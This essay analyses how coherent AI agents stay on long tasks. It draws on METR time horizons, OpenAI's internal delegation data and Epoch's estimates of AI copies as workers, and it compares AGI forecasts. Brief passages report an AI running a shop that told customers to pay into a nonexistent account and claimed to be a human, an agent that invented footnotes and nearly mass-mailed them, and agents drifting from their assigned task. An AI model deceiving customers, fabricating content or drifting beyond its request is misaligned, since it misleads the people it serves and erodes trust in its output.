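An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps only about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Its chance of completing 500 steps is below 1%. But small improvements in per-step accuracy greatly increase the length of task it can complete. At 99.9% per step, the agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the length of task that models can do will double at the same intervals.

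The formula ignores the agent's ability to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose the 99% agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, so the agent completes 100 steps 90% of the time. (Repairs take extra steps, which can also go wrong.) Agents that write software can catch mistakes when a test fails and return to an earlier version. In other work, mistakes are harder to catch or undo. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho describes an OpenAI agent that was copying an article to Epoch's newsletter. Its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers.

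The formula also treats every failure as random, which doesn't match METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin flip, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore seem to come from something in the task that it can't do, and running more copies would help only with the third of tasks with mixed results.

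Other problems build up gradually. An agent can drift from its purpose, as Mollick's agents did when they turned a request to polish some virtual worlds into a rulebook of 204 sections. It can also lose details, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. On a long job, the software makes room by summarising the earlier work. According to OpenAI, each summary may leave out how a component works or why a fix failed. If the reason for a failure is lost, the agent may well try the same fix again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes as it works and search its older messages for anything missing from the notes.

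### METR's time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

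P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^k)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's time horizons as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes *k* about 0.8. An employer who needs 80% success can therefore only give GPT-5 tasks less than a fifth as long as an employer who accepts 50%.

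A time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than a person. METR excludes work that splits easily into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

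| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | just under 5 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first two figures come from the blog emptysqua.re's review of METR's paper, and the last from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled a little more than 14 times in seven years, or about once every six months. Growth has been faster recently. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts current growth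 at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending.

The growth has surprised even people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

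GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, slightly longer than o3's 20. METR says that time horizons at 50% and 80% have grown at very similar rates, but it derives both from a single curve fitted to all of a model's results. When a model gets better at very long tasks, that curve can flatten and lower the model's 80% time horizon. METR (2026) reported in March that other reasonable curves would reduce recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. To measure time horizons at 99% success, METR would need about 300 very varied tasks of each length and almost no scoring mistakes.

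The rate of growth is more certain than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons rose by 28% to 47% when it included people's failed attempts. A consistent error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and outsiders don't have the data to check.

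But some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of length. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth before 2025 may have come from models moving through this easier range. That can't explain the growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it.

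### What the time horizons leave out

METR is running out of long tasks. It has about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and the completion times for many of the longest are estimates because nobody was paid to complete them. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide, and why METR warns against relying on any measurement above 16 hours.

The tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions, a program checks the result, and none requires the agent to work with a person. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

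The comparison with people also favours the models, because METR's professionals are new to each project. A task that takes them two hours might take an established employee much less. A model with a 12-hour time horizon may therefore not succeed even half the time on tasks that take such an employee 12 hours.

In METR's account of the method's limitations, a METR researcher lists further problems. Doubling the time horizon doesn't halve the need for people, for example, because an agent that fails less often probably fails in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes longer to fix. Task length may also not be the right measure of difficulty everywhere. OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not predict whether a model would succeed. Expensive jobs should usually take more hours, and the researcher doesn't know why models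 didn't fail at them more often.

METR has begun to deal with these gaps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

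### Tests that run for days or weeks

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch built with METR, tests whether agents can complete tasks far longer than METR's longest. An agent has to rebuild a real program from scratch, sometimes one with tens of thousands of lines of code, and can work by itself for weeks. In July 2026, well before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best model scored 56%. That score would have been implausible for early 2025 models, which failed half of the one-hour tasks in METR's tests. But rebuilding a program is an unusually favourable kind of long task, because the original defines what the new version should do and the agent never has to decide what is worth building.

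Results from two games that Epoch uses show that a model can stay coherent through a long game and still learn little from it that helps in the next. In Slay the Spire, a card game, a poor choice early on can lose a fight much later. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of their games at the basic difficulty. In EBR-bench, models repeatedly play another complex game, Earthborne Rangers, and Epoch checks whether they improve with practice. In July, it saw little evidence that they did. An employee who repeats a task every month, by contrast, usually gets better at it.

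Running a business is a longer and less orderly test. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. The model sold metal cubes at a loss, let people talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also briefly insisted that it was a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Later that year, with newer models and better tools for tracking stock and customers, the shop mostly made money, though staff could still talk the models into bad deals.

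Andon Labs also simulates this kind of business in Vending-Bench. In the first version, from early 2025, every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's context window filling up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them. The second version starts each model with $500 and runs for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both could evidently keep a business going for the whole year, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn more than $60,000. Today's models are several generations newer and would probably do better.

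The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A reader called Foundation's Edge cites the early scores from 2025 in a comment on Hong and colleagues' results. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Of the failures, 45.6% fell below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or in an unusable form. An incomplete project may be a failure of coherence, but poor quality, the more common problem, is more likely to reflect a lack of skill or judgment. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has since made a large gain on the index.

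### How often OpenAI's agents need help

OpenAI's researchers hand long tasks to coding agents every day, so the company's records show how coherent agents are in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still provide a lot of direction. Over the previous six months, they had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

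The same report calculates that by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much research.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures from a November update that estimated how often agents finish tasks without help.

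| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If errors occurred at a constant rate, the chance of finishing a task twice as long would be the square of the chance of finishing the shorter one. In October that would have been 0.46², or 21%, but the agents succeeded 35% of the time. So either some agents were recovering from mistakes, or many of the failures had little to do with task length.

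Agents' completion rate on longer tasks also rose from 57% of their rate on shorter tasks in March to 76% in October. Both groups of tasks come from the same workplace, so this is fairly direct evidence that coherence on software tasks is improving faster than the skills that shorter tasks require. It isn't conclusive, because the gap in percentage points hardly changed and researchers may have started to delegate different tasks as the agents improved.

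These figures can be roughly compared with METR's time horizons. Suppose that tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. METR's curve then gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 50 minutes on METR's own tasks 13 months before March, and GPT-5 had reached 2.3 hours on them 14 months before October. By this estimate, models' unassisted work at OpenAI is a little over a year behind METR's benchmark and is improving at about the same pace. The margin of error is large because METR's time horizons can easily be wrong by a factor of two and the two organisations estimate human time differently.

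*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion by comparing how reliably agents work inside OpenAI and Google with what METR's trend would predict. Naam's ratios imply that the 80% time horizon is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The predictions for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Naam takes the predictions from an extrapolation based on Epoch's index of model ability, not from METR's measurements.

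Even so, Naam is probably right that reliability has improved slowly. Extending the curve for OpenAI's two groups of tasks down to 80% success gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so the 80% time horizon barely grew while the 50% time horizon more than doubled. These estimates could be far off, because they use tasks of several hours to predict success on tasks of a few minutes. The slow growth might also be explained by researchers sometimes asking for things that turn out to be impossible, or changing their minds halfway, which limits the success rate at any task length. Naam discusses the first of these objections. If one task in ten can't succeed, agents have to complete nearly 90% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR removes such tasks from its tests, which employers can't do with real work.

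### Messy work

At OpenAI, agents' success depends more on the kind of task than on its length. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. That gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two task-length groups in October. Monitoring a training run can take a long time, but most of that time is spent waiting for problems to appear.

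Ho's forecasts at Epoch show the same pattern. In February 2026 Ho tried to automate three parts of the job, and the agents failed at all of them. The first was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters, which Ho thought would take a person several days. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. The second was to write an article from data Ho supplied. After about 40 comments from Ho, Claude Opus 4.5's draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. The third was to copy a finished article to Epoch's website and newsletter, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. An OpenAI agent copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

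Ho gave even odds that AI would manage the website by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article around the end of 2028. Ho thus expected agents to manage a task that takes several days before one that takes two hours. Software is easier to practise and check, and the copying depends on visual computer use, where METR had found much shorter time horizons.

Epoch scored the models in a larger test in October 2026, where 100% would mean that it could safely automate the task. Even the models that averaged 65% were far from that, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that involved judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn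 them into experiments that someone could run. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

Few of these failures look like a loss of coherence. A chart is a short task, and the blank answers in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment came from one bad setting. The error compounded because the model's later conclusions all depended on it, but better memory would not have prevented it. None of the six models in Hong's November retest met the standard either, although they included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of model ability.

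The gains in coherence therefore extend to real software work, with a delay of perhaps a year, but much less clearly to work whose result nobody can specify in advance. Some of METR's new tasks involve that kind of work. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A model could follow its plan perfectly on such a task and still fail because it chose to measure something unimportant.

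## When counting copies as workers would become accurate

An agent that spends a week designing a useless test needs about as much hardware as one that designs a good test, and a count of copies includes both as workers. Epoch has published two such counts, each with a caveat about the copies' abilities.

### Epoch's seven million digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many people's worth of work OpenAI could get from GPT-5. The calculation starts with tokens, the word pieces a model reads and writes. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate from ChatGPT's traffic fell within that range. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, and if each took 4,000 tokens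 and business customers' programs added another quarter, the total was about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion.

The next step is to express a person's work in tokens. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. That gives

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, which may not be true. Epoch therefore made a second estimate from METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full workday. At that rate, the same 19 trillion tokens amount to 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

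The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, and much of the uncertainty is about how many tokens correspond to a given amount of human work. An older method avoids this conversion by dividing the available computing power by that of a human brain, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gives only about 100,000 workers for the same hardware.

Epoch's warning that the count holds only for tasks models can already do matters more than the width of the interval. Epoch says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees. Many tasks were beyond GPT-5 no matter how much computation it used. For the tasks it could do, the count is meaningful. An hour of debugging might cost $50 to $100 from a software engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5, so an employer would have a strong reason to use the model.

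### What one hard hour does to the count

Epoch points out that the exchange rate varies by task. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed, for example. A model with uneven skills therefore has a different number of "workers" for each kind of task, and a count for a whole job has to combine them. Suppose that a share *wᵢ* of a job's hours goes to task *i*, and that the model needs *kᵢ* tokens to do what a person does in an hour of that task. If the hardware produces *T* tokens a day, the number of eight-hour workers is

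N = T / (8 × Σ wᵢkᵢ)

Suppose a model needs 100,000 tokens for each hour of human work in a job, or 800,000 for an eight-hour day. With 19 trillion tokens a day, N is about 24 million. If one of the eight hours is much harder for the model and takes 10 million tokens because it has to try many times, a day's work takes 10.7 million tokens and N falls by more than 90%, to 1.8 million.

Halving the tokens needed for the seven easy hours raises N by only 3%, while halving the tokens needed for the hard hour raises it by almost 90%. If the model can't do the hard hour at all, *k* for that hour is infinite and N is zero, however many chips OpenAI buys. An employer could still give that hour to a person, but the supply of people would then limit output.

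The formula also shows when the count would be accurate for a model with uneven skills. The model must be able to do every task in the job to a standard the employer accepts, and *kᵢ* must account for failed attempts and for checking the results. The exchange rate must be based on the job's real mix of tasks, whereas METR's tasks are all in software. There must also be useful work for each additional copy, and in research there may not be if the copies have to wait for the same experiments. The model's skills don't have to be even. A copy could need 1,000 tokens for one task and a million for another and still replace a worker, as long as the count uses the right average.

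Aschenbrenner's count met the first condition by definition, because he expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents only once AGI existed. That makes his arithmetic much less likely to be wrong, though it leaves open when AGI will arrive.

### More copies with the same skills

Epoch's second count, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026), estimates how many chips the industry could produce from 2025 through 2027, given the expected supply of the high-bandwidth memory that each chip needs, and multiplies that by the number of agents one chip can run. By this estimate, the chips could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees when running today's most capable models. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

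Part of this total comes from longer hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the estimate corresponds to about 33 to 167 million agents running at once. The estimate covers the whole industry and measures only hours, so it does not update the earlier figure of 7 million, which covered one company and tried to measure output. Li and Bye say agents can also work much faster than people, "though the quality of that work varies". Delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips idle past 2027.

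The number of agents in this calculation can grow without the models improving. If the number of chips doubles, so does the number of agents, and each one has the same weak skills as before. The number can even rise when the models get worse. Li and Bye calculate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents if they used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Those agents would match the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees, which is about the entire population of the world. An employer who switched to the cheaper model would gain working hours but probably lose the ability to do some tasks that the best models can do.

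Revenue gives a rough check on whether customers treat these hours as labour. If AI companies' annual revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that the new hardware could earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion at current prices, even if only a fifth of it served paying customers. On the current trend, customers would buy between a fifth and two fifths of what that hardware could sell. But prices may fall a lot before then (one reader of the article argues that they have been halving every quarter), so this is weak evidence that the agents are poor workers.

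### The weakest skill, the average or the skills a job needs

When counting copies as workers becomes accurate depends on which skills have to reach human level and which humans set that level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's model of four abilities gives dates for all but the one based on old question-answering tests. Ten runs of the calculation produced two different solutions.

| Ability | Six of the ten runs | The other four runs |
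|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Already above every human group | Much the same |
| Agentic capabilities | Level with skilled generalists around September 2026, past a committee of experts by mid-2027 | Soon past every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | Above average people, level with experts by spring 2027, past the top performer by mid-2028 | Still below average people |

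The hard hour rules out average skill as the standard for counting copies as workers, because skill in chemistry doesn't make up for a task the model can't do. If average skill were the standard, the models' lead in science would make up for their weaker skills, and the count might already be accurate.

If the weakest skill has to reach expert level, the six runs put the date at about mid-2027. Fluid intelligence reaches that level in the spring. Agentic capabilities reach it no later than when they surpass a committee, because the lab assumes that a committee is at least as good as any of its members. If the weakest skill has to match the best individual, the date is mid-2028.

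For a job that needs scientific knowledge and long tasks but little puzzle-solving, only the date when models pass people at agentic work matters. The two solutions differ less for such a job than for one that needs all three abilities, because both show models passing every human group at agentic work by about mid-2027. They differ much more on fluid intelligence, where the four runs place models below even average people.

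All these dates assume that the record on each axis keeps rising at the rate of the previous year and a half. The lab saw no sign of a slowdown, and progress on agentic work seemed to be speeding up. But in the six runs, the 95% intervals extend years beyond the central dates, though all end by 2035. In the other four, only the intervals for fluid intelligence are fairly narrow. The agentic dates are also less secure because the positions of the human groups on that axis are based on only a handful of measurements.

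In the six runs, today's best models are already above average people on all three axes of ability. If those axes covered everything in an ordinary office job, each copy could replace an average office worker now, and AI companies would have tens of millions of such workers to sell. Yet none of the models that Epoch tested in November could do the work of Epoch's staff to an employee's standard. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Epoch's researchers are not average workers, but the likelier explanation is that the three axes leave out much of what jobs require. None of them directly measures taste, or the ability to keep learning from experience, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero. So the dates when models pass people on these axes are better read as the earliest dates when counting copies as workers could be accurate.

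### What the forecasts of AGI demand

Counting copies as workers would be much more accurate for a model with no serious weaknesses. Some forecasts give a date for such a model, but they differ greatly in how good its weakest skill must be.

Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind, sets the least demanding threshold. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes a scale that starts with minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Legg puts the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%. Such an agent needs only an ordinary person's level of skill, but it needs that level at every one of these tasks. Ordinary people can also learn a job over several months. If the definition includes that ability, minimal AGI is close to what would make it accurate to count copies as ordinary office workers,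 and models still have some way to go. If it doesn't, a copy might match a person on every familiar task but never learn a job well enough to be a useful employee.

Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Full AGI would cover the entire range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Counting copies as expert workers would be accurate only when models were closer to full AGI, at least within each expert's field. On Legg's forecast, copies could therefore replace ordinary workers several years before they could replace the best ones.

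Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, now expects AGI in two to three years, down from three to five, according to Hunt's *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (2026). That would put AGI in 2028 or 2029, though DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome first, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). By AGI, Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity.

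For counting workers, a model's broad range of abilities matters more than whether it passes the Einstein Test. Nearly all accountants would fail the test, so a model could fail it and still be an excellent accountant, and a model that passed could be unable to run an office. The forecast doesn't specify how weak the weakest of those abilities may be.

### Automating AI research first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the earliest dates and sets the most demanding final standard. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The second is an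 AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything and can automate all white-collar work. They give this a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028.

The first milestone doesn't depend on skills that AI research doesn't use. A model could reach it while being very bad at arranging summer camps. Counting its copies as AI researchers would then be fairly accurate, but counting them as workers in general would not. The second milestone requires a model to beat the best people even at its weakest skill. This is far more than Legg's minimal AGI requires, yet the dates are almost the same, because Lifland and colleagues expect the automated researchers to fix the remaining weaknesses quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that limitations such as needing far more data than people do will "melt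 away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted that debate, gives the fullest argument for expecting this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, apparently without being able to ask profound mathematical questions of its own. He thinks AI research suits such a model even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but a lab mostly wants to know whether a new method makes its models better. It can measure that, for example by testing how well a model predicts text it did not see in training or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

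Cindy Wu objects that someone has to define such measures first, and that most of the work is turning vague goals into ones a model can't cheat on. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good general measures already exist and that better learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for text and images of all kinds. Early reasoning models were trained on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same training method now helps in many fields.

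This argument is stronger than the claim that training on one skill improves another, for which the evidence is mixed. A better learning method can improve every skill for which a developer has data, so the question is who can supply the data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. If the same is true for office skills, automated researchers could fix models' weaknesses in them. But developers spend heavily on data for particular industries, which suggests that it may not be true.

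The evidence for 2027 comes mainly from one company. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI causes around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of reaching that level by November below 4%. But Patel says METR's finding is about well-scoped tasks, which models are already good at. It is little evidence of whether models are catching up in the parts of research where they are weak.

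One of those weak parts is research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. When Lifland and colleagues fit their main model to METR's estimate, it typically puts the taste of September 2026's AI at the level of a median researcher and predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. That level of taste seems generous, since METR's staff found none of the tests that AI models designed for them useful, though this was a single task. Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out further speed-up from automation, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extends Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI does. Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

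The forecasts also depend on a judgement about how capable a model must be to reach a milestone. For an earlier milestone, the automation of programming, the group used METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo had required a model to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but reduced this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponded to full automation of programming, and had started to look for other measures.

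Others who follow the same evidence give later dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, though, Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, doubts that automated researchers could make so much progress with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil gives such runaway improvement a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

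### How an earlier forecast turned out

The AI Futures Project's record gives some idea of how much to trust these dates. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI progress through 2027 in enough detail to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. With data up to July, the figure rose to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to reaching superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

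This is a good result for such an aggressive forecast. Most other forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind. The median answer was around 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd had forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. Models reached 53% a year early.

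Forecasters made much smaller errors about how AI would affect work. They typically expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. So people who underestimated progress on benchmarks by years, or by decades in mathematics, were roughly right about jobs. We would expect this if AI improved fastest at skills that could not complete a whole job by themselves, though slow adoption by employers would produce the same pattern.

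### Benchmarks first, workers later

Sceptics can therefore accept that benchmark scores have risen faster than they expected and still expect human-level AI to take a long time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that they may expect this because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, in which case a year of surprisingly high scores gives them little reason to change their mind.

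Patel holds part of this view, although he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He writes that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", and calls it a narrow intelligence. He thinks people have a naive idea of automation if they wonder why such a model hasn't already taken over all office work. In his view, current models are worse than people at almost everything except a few fields with many checkable measures of success. If he is right, counting copies as workers is badly wrong today but would become accurate within about four years, mostly through progress in one of those fields.

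OpenAI's records suggest that its agents' unassisted work on software ran a little over a year behind METR's benchmark. The same delay would move the four-ability model's date for expert-level work from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and its date for the top performer to mid-2029. The delay is longer where employers need reliability. According to Todd, models could already complete three-hour tasks on METR's benchmark with 80% reliability in April 2026. The rough extrapolation from OpenAI's records gives about 16 minutes at the same reliability in October, 11 times shorter. Agents have the most practice in software, so the delay could be longer in other work.

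Narayanan would not expect a date, since he thinks no lab result will suddenly replace everyone. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040, about 13 years after the industry will have built the hardware in Epoch's estimate.
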